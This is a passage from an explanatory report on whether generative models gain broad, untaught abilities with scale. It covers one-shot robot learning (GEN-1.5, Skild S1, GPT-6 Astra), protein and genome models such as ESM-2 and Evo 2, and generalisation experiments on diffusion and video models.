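All of these results needed fine-tuning, so none resembles what users could do with GPT-3. GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, comes much closer. A person demonstrates a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and the recorded camera images and movements go into the model's context window. The robot then attempts the task with its own grippers, without any change to the model's weights. The window holds 30 seconds, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for what the robot has just seen and done.

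Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks. According to CHIP's *Rewolucja w robotyce?* (2026), six of the tasks were unscrewing a jar, taking money out of a wallet, stacking cups, sweeping up rubbish, opening a book and unzipping a pencil case.

The company also measured how little fine-tuning the model needs. Earlier robot models typically took tens of thousands of gradient steps (single adjustments of the weights) to learn a new task.

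| Data for the new task | Gradient steps | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59% on ten tasks |
| One minute | 1 | 66.5% on one task |
| Five minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% on ten tasks |

Ten fine-tuning steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that fine-tuning mostly rearranges what the model has already learned. Adapting a robot now clearly takes less robot data than the hour per task that GEN-1 used, although GEN-1 was far more reliable on its tasks.

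Generalist calls the 83% result "few-shot learning" and compares it with GPT-3's few-shot scores, which is misleading because the 83% required fine-tuning. Only the 59% comes from in-context learning. The company reports no score for prompts with several demonstrations of the same task, which would be closer to GPT-3's few-shot tests. *Watch Once, Learn Fast* (Harvey, 2026) also notes that what GEN-1.5 learns from a prompt doesn't last. Once the demonstration leaves the context window, the robot has to see it again.

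Other examples are videos without success rates, so their reliability is unclear. Given separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking money out of it, the robot did one after the other and worked out the movements in between. If two independent tasks each had a 59% success rate, both would succeed only 35% of the time. The robot could also follow demonstrations from a simulator, although its pretraining contained no simulated data, and it sometimes copied the movements of a person's bare hands.

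### The banana and the dustpan

The most widely reported examples involve tools. Generalist showed the model how to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with other objects. The robot swept with a banana, but when given a dustpan, it instead got the block onto the pan, lifted it and tipped the block into the bowl. In another test, it removed a sheet of paper that was covering the bowl.

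These results came from fine-tuning, not prompting. Generalist had trained the sweeping model on five minutes of demonstrations, and the model that removed the paper had only one gradient step of fine-tuning. The results are still striking because the demonstrations included no dustpan or paper, yet the goal seems to have carried over.

To check whether the dustpan trick was in the pretraining data, the company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes and found nothing close. Most developers of image and video models haven't reported checking this much. But the search would miss a few seconds of sweeping that nobody had described, which the data could contain because people use dustpans at home.

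Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that results like these were "washing away" his worry that robots got all their generalisation from language models. A test by the independent evaluator Robocurve makes this less certain. The day after the announcement, Robocurve found that Opus 5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, could also put a block in a paper-covered bowl by controlling a robot directly. Opus 5 took seven minutes, which is far too slow to be useful, while a specialised model takes seven seconds. But a model evidently doesn't need Generalist's recordings to work out that it must remove the paper first.

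### Does the demonstration teach or remind?

A demonstration might teach GEN-1.5 a new task or only indicate which familiar task to do. Chen's team used arbitrary rules to distinguish between these possibilities in speech, but Generalist's ten tasks don't distinguish between them. The company says it did not deliberately include the tasks in the training data, but they may still be there. It had earlier described its collection as including every manipulation task that people can think of, and with thousands of contributors, the data probably includes someone opening a jar.

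Generalist describes the process as close to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". The ability would still be untaught in the sense that GPT-3's translation was. The company says it didn't train the model to use demonstrations and pretrained it only on continuous stretches of recording, so pretraining included no sudden cuts from a demonstration to a new scene.

Generalist has not reported two comparisons that would help show whether the robot is following the demonstration. One is the success rate without any demonstration. A robot facing a closed jar might try to open it anyway. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* quotes Jim Fan as saying that with enough data, a model often "just knows" what to do in a familiar scene. The other is the success rate after a demonstration of the wrong task. If a robot leaves the jar alone after watching someone unzip a pouch, the demonstration is affecting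 which task it attempts.

The company offers two hypotheses for where the ability came from, both borrowed from research on language models. Physical activities may be unevenly distributed, with some common, many rare, and each tending to occur in clusters. Alternatively, work may be so repetitive that the model learned to spot a pattern and continue it. The company has not tested either hypothesis.

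All the figures for GEN-1.5 come from Generalist. Journalists have seen the robots at work, and Xataka's *Hasta ahora había que entrenar a un robot para cada tarea nueva* reports that Wired found them inconsistent and that the company agreed skills from a prompt are less reliable than trained ones. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a measured test since August, and Generalist still gives access through a waiting list.

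### A curve from a rival

GEN-1.5 trained for more than eight months, and Generalist's chart shows its prediction error falling throughout. The company has not published a curve showing how in-context success varies with model size, data or training time. The error curve doesn't isolate the effect of longer training, because the engineers also changed the architecture and algorithms along the way. Generalist credits those changes with "step-change gains".

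Its rival Skild AI has published such a curve. Skild trained two otherwise nearly identical sets of its robot model on 1,000 to 100,000 hours of data. One set received each task as a video demonstration, the other as a written instruction. With the least training data, the written version did better on familiar tasks, with a success rate of 53% against 43%. With the most data, the video version reached 66% on unfamiliar tasks, against 9% for the written version. Skild estimates that the written version needs fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations of each new task to match that 66%.

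Skild's study is the best evidence that robots get better at learning from a demonstration as their training data grows. Skild calls the relationship a predictable scaling law, which suggests steady improvement rather than a leap. The study does not cover model size, and like Generalist's, it is a company's own test.

The 66% is also a score per step, and a person intervened after failures so the robot could try the remaining steps. At that rate, a robot working alone would finish a task of five independent steps about 13% of the time. Skild's demonstrations run to dozens of steps. They include cooking a pancake and potting a plant, which the robot began 11 minutes after the team started recording the demonstration. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told The Robot Report that these are not "three-second, four-second tasks", which fairly describes how they differ from Generalist's. Videos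 of a few successes don't show how often the robot fails.

But S1 learns in context because Skild trained it specifically to follow demonstrations. Paxton thinks such training is usually necessary, because the ability doesn't seem to arise naturally in robots as it does in language models. GEN-1.5 would be an exception if Generalist's account is right. Paxton also describes earlier robots that learned from single demonstrations, including one that a team led by Edward Johns taught a thousand tasks in a day, with one demonstration per task. The advance in August 2026 was doing this with a large general model and, in Generalist's case, apparently without training for it.

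### Astra moves the arm itself

Language models have helped control robots since 2022, usually by breaking a job into steps for another program to carry out. GPT-6 Astra can specify the positions of a robot's gripper itself. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it painted a good likeness after five attempts. It also briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models.

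Robot control improved greatly in a short time. In July 2026, Anthropic tested general-purpose models on LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm. The best succeeded 5.5% of the time, while the specialised model MolmoAct scored 86%. Robocurve, which is independent of both OpenAI and Anthropic, then found that Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded at placing a block in a bowl 5% of the time, and Astra 95%.

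All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates some jumps of this kind, but it can't fully account for this one. Suppose the task took 20 movements and all had to be right. For success to rise from 5% to 95%, the error rate per movement would have to fall about fiftyfold, from about 14% to 0.3%. The larger doubt is that this is one simple task. The two models also come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show whether size, data or training method made the difference.

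Astra pauses for seconds before each movement, which makes it too slow for most real work. "Currently it's not very useful," Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Understanding Robots. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that it will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on a robot's own computer, so the robot would need a smaller model whenever its connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

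### 2023, 2026 or not yet

Astra has the strongest claim to breadth because the same model also writes software and prepares documents, but most of the evidence for its range in robotics comes from selected demonstrations. GEN-1.5's ten tasks involve varied objects and movements, but they are all short tasks for a pair of grippers, and the GPT-3 paper covered many more, with dozens of benchmarks.

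GEN-1.5 best meets the requirement that nobody taught the ability, if the company's account of its training is accurate. RT-2 meets it for concepts such as Taylor Swift but largely fails for movements, which Google taught it through remote control. It is hard to say whether Astra meets it. According to *Understanding Robots*, some of Astra's robot tasks almost certainly weren't in its training data, but outsiders can't check.

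Astra's block-in-bowl result looks sudden, but GEN-1.5's ability looks less so. Generalist reports that, during training, the number of gradient steps needed for a new task fell from hundreds to tens and then to one before anyone tried zero. Going from one step to none changes how people can use a robot, because it no longer needs training for a new task, but it may only continue the earlier decline.

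The evidence that scale produces new abilities is incomplete for all three. RT-2's largest version was its best, GEN-0's larger models predicted movements better, and Skild's robots learned more from a demonstration when they had trained on more data. Nobody has shown that GEN-1.5's or Astra's new abilities appear in a large version but not in a small one trained the same way.

People date the GPT-3 moment of robotics differently largely because they weigh these properties differently. Understanding AI chose RT-2, from 2023, because of how widely it generalised from web knowledge. Ted Xiao, a listed contributor to *RT-2* (Brohan and colleagues, 2023), puts more weight on learning from a prompt. Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* reports that he called learning a task from one demonstration the "holy grail" of the field and said that GEN-1.5 reminded him of first using GPT-3. Paxton thinks the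 essential feature of such a moment is that someone without a robotics degree can teach a robot to solve their own problem, and he sees only hints of that so far. The Information places the moment in the future because robots still struggle with jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables. That is a stricter standard than GPT-3 met in 2020, when it could not reliably add two five-digit numbers.

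## Proteins and genomes: what larger models gained and did not gain

The models in the earlier cases learned almost entirely from data that people produced. Proteins and genomes come from evolution, so they test whether larger models also gain broad abilities from data that humans did not produce. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. They write DNA with four letters. A network can learn from either in much the same way as from text.

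### How a sequence model scores a mutation

ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, learned by filling in gaps. The trainers hid 15% of the amino acids in each protein, and the network predicted them from the rest. To score a mutation, a researcher hides the amino acid at that position and compares two of the model's probabilities:

score = log p(new amino acid | rest of the protein) − log p(original amino acid | rest of the protein)

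Suppose the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.60, a chemically similar one 0.20 and a very different one 0.003. Changing to the similar one scores −1.1 and to the different one −5.3, so the second mutation is more likely to be harmful. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the next letter instead of filling in gaps. Its users compare the probability of a whole stretch of DNA with and without the mutation.

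The method works because organisms with harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants, which makes those mutations rare in the sequences that biologists collect. The model needs no examples of mutations labelled harmful or harmless.

### Larger models and the shape of proteins

*Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions of six sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, using perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of amino acids the model is choosing between. It is 20 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. It fell from 10.45 for the smallest model to 6.37 for the largest.

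The team then tested whether the models had learned how proteins fold. They trained a second network on experimental structures to convert ESM-2's internal activity into a position for every atom, and tested it on proteins left out of the training. They scored the results from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means roughly the right overall fold. The largest model reached 0.72 on one set of 194 proteins and 0.55 on another of 51, gains of 14% and 17% over the 150-million-parameter model. Across the models, lower perplexity went with better structure scores, with correlations of −1.00 on the first set and −0.99 on the second.

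Predictions for some individual proteins improved abruptly. The error for 7QQA fell from 7.0 to 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) between 35 million and 150 million parameters, and the error for T1056 fell from 4.0 to 2.6 between 3 billion and 15 billion. The changes before and after these steps were much smaller. The scoring can't have created the jumps, because an error in ångströms has no pass/fail threshold.

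Luck in training might have contributed, though. The loss on T1056 fell by about 1.2 in the same step. *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared five copies of the older protein model ESM-1v that differed only in their random seeds. The copies' losses differed by more than 0.5 on about a tenth of the proteins, and by 1.2 on the most variable one. With only one model at each size, a jump on a single chosen protein is weak evidence that size caused the jump.

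Larger models helped most with proteins that had few relatives in the training data, where accuracy kept rising as the models grew. Small models already did well on proteins with many relatives, and larger ones added little.

### Evo 2 and harmful variants

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two versions of the model, with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The training data covered bacteria, plants, animals and other life, but included only one human genome, the standard reference, so it did not show how DNA varies between people.

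The team tested it on ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants known to be harmful or harmless. On single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, the larger model came fourth and the smaller one fifth, behind three more specialised systems. Both beat all the others on insertions, deletions and similar changes in coding DNA, although some of the strongest rivals can't score such changes. They also did best on variants in non-coding DNA and on variants that disrupt splicing, the cutting and joining of a gene's RNA copy. The best result on coding variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, came from a separate classifier that the team trained on labelled variants, so it doesn't count as an untaught ability.

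As a safety measure, the team left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data. The model's scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses showed no correlation with laboratory results. Its skill evidently depends on having seen related sequences rather than on general rules of chemistry that would apply to any protein.

An independent test was less favourable. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on ACVRL1, a gene involved in an inherited blood vessel disorder. It measured the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen harmful variant as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Evo 2 scored 0.797. On 39 variants that several systems could all score, it got 0.708, while the specialised AlphaMissense got 0.935. Only 11 of the 39 were in the harmless group, so the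 exact figures are uncertain.

### Scores that peak at a medium size

A laboratory can measure the effects of mutations by making thousands of versions of one protein and testing how well each works. *ProteinGym*, by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, turned such experiments into a benchmark. According to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), the benchmark includes 217 experiments covering millions of mutated sequences. Models are usually scored by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the experiment and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

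On this benchmark, several model families get worse beyond a certain size. The first three rows of the table come from Hou's paper, and the last row comes from a survey by the blogger arogozhnikov (2026).

| Family | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |
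| ProSST, which also receives the protein's structure | About 110 million | Larger versions |

The same survey cites an analysis by Pascal Notin, one of the benchmark's creators, which found that scores level off after about 1 billion parameters and fall after about 5 billion. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* reran the ESM models on 94 human proteins from ProteinGym and also found that scores peaked, at 650 million parameters.

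Performance does not always decline as models grow. *ProtLingo* (2026) reports that larger models of the standard design generally scored highest among those its developers evaluated themselves.

Notin's analysis also puts Evo 2 near the bottom of the ProteinGym ranking, although Brixi's team calls it competitive with the best protein models that predict the next amino acid. Both can be true. Hou and colleagues find that models of this kind predict the effects of mutations relatively badly because they can't use the amino acids on both sides of a mutation at once. ProteinGym also contains proteins from human viruses such as Zika, which probably lowers Evo 2's average.

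### Why lower loss can give worse scores

ESM-2's loss kept falling as the model grew to 15 billion parameters, but its ProteinGym score peaked at a smaller size and then declined. OpenAI's early image models showed a milder mismatch, in which classification kept improving although the loss hardly fell.

Loss measures how well a model predicts the amino acid that is actually at each position, while a biologist wants to know whether a different one would also work there. The model's predictions help answer that question as long as it is confident only at positions where evolution allows little change. But a large model may be confident at every position because its training data included that protein or a close relative.

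A protein might have one essential position and another where almost any amino acid would work. Suppose a medium-sized model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.95 at the essential position and 0.30 at the other. If the other 19 amino acids share the remainder equally, a mutation scores −5.9 at the essential position and −2.1 at the other. A larger model that gives the original 0.95 at both positions has a lower loss, but every mutation now scores −5.9, so a biologist can't use the scores to tell which position is essential. A very small model that gives all 20 amino acids the same probability has the same problem, because every mutation scores zero.

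Hou and colleagues tested ESM-2 models of different sizes on PTEN, a much-studied protein in which about 20% of mutations are harmful. The 150-million-parameter model did better than both the 8-million and 15-billion-parameter models. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measurements of cell growth and 0.46 with measurements of the protein's stability, while the other two models scored below 0.3 on both. The largest model gave the original amino acid a probability close to 1 at nearly every position.

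Across 154 ProteinGym experiments, scores were best when the model's average loss on the natural protein was about 1.2, equivalent to giving each original amino acid a probability of 0.3. Scores fell when the loss was higher or lower. Within the best range, all six sizes of ESM-2 did about equally well, so larger models seem to score worse mainly because their loss falls below that range on more proteins.

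Models trained on a single family of related proteins don't show this pattern. At the 10% of positions where the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 was most confident, an average of 9.0 of the 19 possible mutations were harmful. At the 10% where EVE, a model trained separately on each family, was most confident, the average was 12.8, so EVE's confidence was a better guide to which positions matter.

### Data, objective or test

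Researchers disagree about what to change. Some think the larger models had too little training data. *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets* points out that Meta did not train the larger ESM-2 models on more proteins than the smaller ones, which may have limited their gains. *ProteomeLM* describes a related model whose loss improved up to 112 million parameters but not at 328 million, and its developers also suspect too little data.

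Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, tested the effect of data directly using 14 copies of a small model, AMPLIFY, each trained on the proteins in a public database in a different year from 2011 to 2024. The ProteinGym score fluctuated, and it fell between 2018 and 2021 although the database gained about a billion sequences. Newer sequences increasingly resembled ones already in the database. Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not yet reached saturation, but this is a generous reading of an uneven curve, especially with only one training run per year.

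Laboratory measurements helped far more. Without any measurements, the best year's model averaged a correlation of 0.38. When the team fitted a simple formula to the model's internal activity using 10% of each experiment's results, the correlation with the remaining results rose to 0.52, and with 80% it reached about 0.675. Part of this gain is easy to get, because the same position in the protein could appear in both the fitting and the test data. A formula that used only the letters of the protein sequence, without AMPLIFY, did better than the one that used AMPLIFY until the team supplied a large number of measurements.

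More sequences did raise the zero-shot score for one well-studied protein, β-lactamase, from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years. A single earlier experiment on the same protein was enough to give a score of about 0.6.

ProGen3's results are hard to explain by data alone. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports using 3.4 billion full-length proteins, yet the untuned models still did best at 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. According to arogozhnikov's survey, the larger ProGen3 models usually did better after further training for the tasks being tested. The larger models may therefore contain useful knowledge that the probability score does not capture, in which case the objective and the scoring method would be more to blame than size. But extra training does not always favour larger models, since a small network added to ESM-2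 and trained on statistics from related proteins still worked best with the 650-million-parameter version.

The survey argues that protein sequences alone probably can't teach a model enough, because they lack the worked problems found in web text. Adding information about what each protein does might supply what is missing.

Another reply, which Carlin makes in a blog post, is that researchers misuse ProteinGym by averaging the results of very different experiments, such as how tightly an antibody binds and how fast a cell grows, into one number. An average can hide gains on some tasks, but *Fitness Landscape for Antibodies 2* reports separate results for several properties of antibodies and still finds little benefit from size. Larger models predicted binding and clumping about as well as smaller ones did, and heat resistance only marginally better. Hou's team also found the same peak at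 a moderate loss on a separate collection of stability measurements.

### Proteins and genomes against the four tests

Evo 2 is broad in that it scores variants in proteins, RNA and regulatory DNA across very different species. But it always scores them by how much less probable a change makes the sequence. GPT-3's tasks, such as translation, arithmetic and word puzzles, were more varied.

Mutation scoring is more clearly untaught than most abilities in the earlier cases. The models were trained on sequences without laboratory results or medical labels, so they could not have memorised the answers. ESM-2's structure prediction is not untaught in the same way, because Lin's team needed known structures to extract it from the model, much as OpenAI needed labelled photographs to test Image GPT. Evo 2 also shows some sign of learning from a prompt. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that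 the model beat Qwen language models of similar size in tests by Breslow's team that involved picking up a rule from examples.

ESM-2's average structure scores rose steadily with model size, so the evidence for a sudden gain is limited to individual proteins. Evo 2 came in only two sizes, which ranked next to each other on single-letter coding variants. The larger model had also trained on almost four times as much data.

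ESM-2 is a better test of the effect of scale because Meta trained six sizes on the same collection of proteins. Structure prediction improved up to 15 billion parameters, but mutation scoring was best at 650 million, so the best model size can depend on the biological task.

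## What counts as generalisation in a generative model

Claims that a model generalises often leave out what was new, which can be the sample, the combination of parts, the kind of data or the task. Each calls for different evidence. Evo 2, for example, generalised to a new task but not to a new kind of data. It could score mutations although it wasn't trained to, but its scores were useless for proteins from human viruses, which its developers had left out of the training data.

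| What is new | Example | Evidence that would establish it | How memorisation can imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample | A portrait of a person who doesn't exist | The training data has no close match, and a model trained on other photographs produces much the same face | The model slightly distorts a training photograph, and nobody spots the original |
| The combination | A small blue triangle, from a model that has seen small shapes, blue shapes and triangles, but never all three at once | The trainers held back many combinations, and the model gets most of them right | The combination did occur somewhere in a huge collection |
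| The data | Outlining objects in comics after learning to do it in photographs | Accuracy holds up as the test moves further from the training data | The test data is closer to the training data than it looks |
| The task | Repeating a sentence in another person's voice after 16 pairs of examples, as MiMo-Audio does | The model follows a rule that the training data can't have contained | The training data contains the task with its answers |

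The clearest evidence comes from researchers who train small models themselves, because they control the training data. Their experiments show how each kind of generalisation can arise, but they can't establish what a commercial model has learned.

### When a model stops copying

A model that only returned stored training photographs would still impress anyone who hadn't seen the originals. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this kind of copying that doesn't rely only on searching for matches. The researchers trained two diffusion models on separate sets of celebrity photographs, with no pictures in common, and started both from the same random noise. If the models were copying, they should produce different faces, because their training photographs were different.

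When trained on up to 100 photographs each, the models returned near copies of their training pictures. With 1,000, a generated face still resembled one of the photographs but had some distortions. With 100,000, the two models produced almost the same face, and it no longer looked like anyone in either training set. At that point, each model also removed noise equally well from new photographs and training photographs.

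The result is good evidence that the models had learned about faces in general, but it doesn't prove that they had learned correctly, since two networks of the same design can share a mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their networks rely on wave-like patterns that follow the outlines in a picture. These patterns suit photographs, but the networks also used them on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better. The number 100,000 applies only to small pictures of a single subject. The training data for a model trained on the whole web may include millions of pictures of a common object and only two of a rare one, so the model could generalise about the common object but copy its pictures of the rare one.

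### Why perfect training would produce only copies

It is surprising that diffusion models produce anything new, because a model that did its training exercise perfectly would only copy. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why. For a noisy picture made from a × clean picture + b × noise, the best possible guess at the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training pictures:

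best guess = w₁ × picture 1 + w₂ × picture 2 + …

where the weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−dᵢ² / 2b²)

The weights add up to 1, and dᵢ is the distance between the noisy picture and a × picture i. Suppose there are only two training pictures, and d² is 4 larger for picture 2. When b is 2, the weights are 62% and 38%, and the guess is a blurred mixture. When b has fallen to 0.5, picture 1 has more than 99.9% of the weight. Each step moves the partly cleaned image closer to picture 1, which increases that picture's weight again, until the output is an exact copy of it.

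A model can therefore create something new only by falling short of its training goal. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process a picture through small windows. These networks fall short in a useful way because each pixel depends only on its surroundings and the same rule applies everywhere in the picture. In effect, the network weights the training pictures separately for every small patch. One patch can come from the corner of one photograph and its neighbour from the middle of another, as long as they fit together. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of patches.

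The theory gives a formula that generates pictures without training a network. Its only setting is the patch size at each stage of noise removal, which Kamb and Ganguli adjusted to match trained networks. They compared the formula's pictures with those the networks made from the same noise. The median agreement was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, for the best network design on each of four collections of small pictures. The theory also accounts for generated pictures of people with three arms. In the last stages of noise removal, each patch depends on such a small area that one side of the body has no influence on the other.

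The formula works less well for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other. On CIFAR-10, agreement fell to 0.77, and the networks' pictures contained more coherent objects than the formula's. Since attention is common in modern generators, local patches probably explain only part of what they do. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) offers a theory in which a diffusion model builds large features from smaller ones, much as a grammar builds sentences from phrases. The theory predicts an abrupt change at a certain stage of the diffusion process, which Favero reports finding in images and text. It also predicts that the number of training examples a model needs grows far more slowly than exponentially with the size of the data.

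Kadkhodaie's team describes models that have learned the general distribution of faces, while Kamb and Ganguli describe models that assemble fragments of their training pictures. These accounts may be more similar than they sound, because two sets of 100,000 faces contain nearly the same range of eyes, chins and hair, so images assembled from either set could look alike. Both accounts concern generating new samples, but a model could produce new faces indefinitely without being able to do any other task with a face.

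### Small blue triangles

Compositional generalisation means putting familiar parts together in a combination absent from training. For example, *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead.

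One study trained a small diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which gives eight combinations. The training pictures covered only four of these: a starting combination and the three that differ from it in one property. The model received the properties as a three-digit code instead of a sentence, so a failure couldn't come from misreading the text.

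The model learned the other four combinations in order of their distance from the training data. It could draw rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but drew nearly everything red until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it began to use blue in combinations that differed in one property from a training combination. The small blue triangle differed in at least two properties from every training combination, and the model didn't begin to draw it in blue until around the fortieth pass, when it did so quite suddenly.

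Okawa's team scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities from small classifiers, one each for shape, colour and size. If the shape and size are certainly right but the classifier gives the correct colour a probability of only 0.1, the product is 0.1 while the average is 0.7. During training, the average rose smoothly and the product jumped. Schaeffer's team had argued that such jumps are a mirage that disappears under a smooth measure, but Okawa's team considers the smooth measure misleading because it counts a red triangle as good progress towards a blue one. The separate scores for the three properties help to settle the matter here, because they show that the model learned to change colour much later than the other properties. The jump therefore had a real cause, since the lack of that one skill held back the whole combination.

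They also give a simple formula for how this works in general. If a model has a chance p of learning a given skill at each step of training, and a task needs n independent skills, the chance that it can do the task after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p at 5%, a model has a 64% chance of having learned a given skill after 20 steps and a 95% chance after 60. Its chance of having learned all five skills needed for a task rises from 11% to 79% over the same period. The time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of skills, so a model that has learned most of the basic skills could gain many combinations at almost the same time. That would look like a GPT-3-style jump in breadth, although the formula assumes that models learn skills independently and never forget them.

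A model trained on every part can still fail to combine them correctly. In another experiment, the training combinations tied one property too closely to small triangles, and the model drew small triangles when the code specified small circles. Fine-tuning on the missing combinations did not fix this and sometimes erased abilities the model already had. The panda may be a similar case, since nearly all photographs of pandas show the same colours. Okawa and colleagues found a partly similar order of learning in pictures of faces, but they warn against applying results from such small models directly to large ones.

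### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Researchers can test generalisation to new data precisely with physics, because a law of motion applies at every speed. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to make videos of balls that move steadily, collide or fly in an arc, then trained video models to continue each video from its first frames. The simulator also supplied the correct continuation.

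Using a larger model and more data improved accuracy for speeds within the training range. The team's project page, *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, reports that the error in a steadily moving ball's speed fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a larger one trained on 3 million. Measuring the speed from the simulator's own videos already gives an error of 0.010, so the larger model's result was almost perfect. For speeds outside the training range, neither a larger model nor more data solved the problem.

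Kang and colleagues conclude from the mistakes that the models imitated the closest training example. When the training balls all moved fast, a slow ball in the test tended to speed up. When the team added mirror images, so that the training balls moved in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed. A model that had learned that a ball keeps its speed and direction would do neither. The team also concludes that closeness depended most on colour, then size, then speed, and least on shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, for example, a model turned a blue ball into a blue square.

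Gaps inside the range were much less of a problem. A model trained only on very slow and very fast balls got intermediate speeds wrong, but it could fill the remaining gaps once some of the middle speeds were put back in the training data. For collisions, the model performed well even with a large gap in the data, as long as there were examples on all sides of it.

New combinations of objects fell in between. In a more complicated simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible sets. The team held out ten of these sets for testing, and people judged how many of the generated videos looked physically abnormal.

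| Sets of objects in training | Abnormal videos, familiar sets | Abnormal videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The middle column hardly changes, so a test on familiar sets would not have shown the improvement. When a smaller model was trained on all 60 sets, 24% of its videos on the new sets were abnormal, so model size helped too. But most of the gain came from more varied combinations, and the team recommends increasing that variety instead of just adding more video.

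These models learned only from simple shapes. Commercial video models are trained on far more varied footage, but *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the best current models often break physical laws. It also finds that a moving object starts with several candidate positions in each frame, and that only one remains by about the fifth of 50 noise-removal steps. The model therefore seems to determine the movement across the whole clip early on, which is another reason to doubt that Veo 3 works through a problem frame by frame.

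Such models may still have learned some physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) ran the generation process backwards from real videos and found a clear signal in the models' internal activity of whether a scene was physically plausible, even for laws that the models broke in their own videos. This is compatible with the findings of Kang's team, which measured the models' output. The linear probe on Image GPT had similarly found information about objects that users had no way to ask for. But a signal that researchers can detect inside a network need not affect what the model generates, so these results are evidence of what training leaves in the network and not yet of an ability.

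Success also varies with the kind of physics. *LikePhys* (2025) tested whether video models prefer physically valid videos to invalid ones. The models' error rates were lowest for optical effects such as reflections and shadows, between 30% and 40% for running taps and falling drops, and often above 70% for complex river flows. The paper suggests that models do best on optical effects because large image and video datasets contain so many examples of them.

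### Counting what a model has seen

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured how a model's performance on a concept varies with the number of examples. They listed 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of bird, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five public collections of captioned pictures. A picture counted only if both the caption and an automatic tagging program identified the concept. They compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP-type models, which match pictures with text, and 24 image generators.

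Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count. For example, a model that recognised a bird 40% of the time after 1,000 pictures and 50% after 10,000 would need about 100,000 to reach 60%. The main measure for the generators was an automatic rating of how attractive their pictures looked. This is less convincing than accuracy, but human ratings followed a similar trend.

Models might do better on common concepts only because the training data contains near copies of the test pictures. To check this, the team took a collection of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test pictures. The model trained on the rest did much worse overall, which suggests that near copies had helped, but its performance still followed how often each concept appeared in the training data. The trend also appeared in models trained only on artificial pictures and captions.

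Udandarao and colleagues also gathered 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. Across 40 models, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the larger models, so scale may help with rare concepts even without new pictures of them. However, some of these models had also trained on different data.

Udandarao and colleagues use "zero-shot" more strictly than Brown's team did. They mean success with concepts that were absent from training, whereas Brown's team meant success without examples in the prompt. Udandarao's result is strong evidence against zero-shot ability in the stricter sense for these models. It is weaker evidence about untaught tasks, because a generator can be trained on millions of pictures of dogs without any in which the dog's outline is marked in white.

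### Where learning from examples comes from

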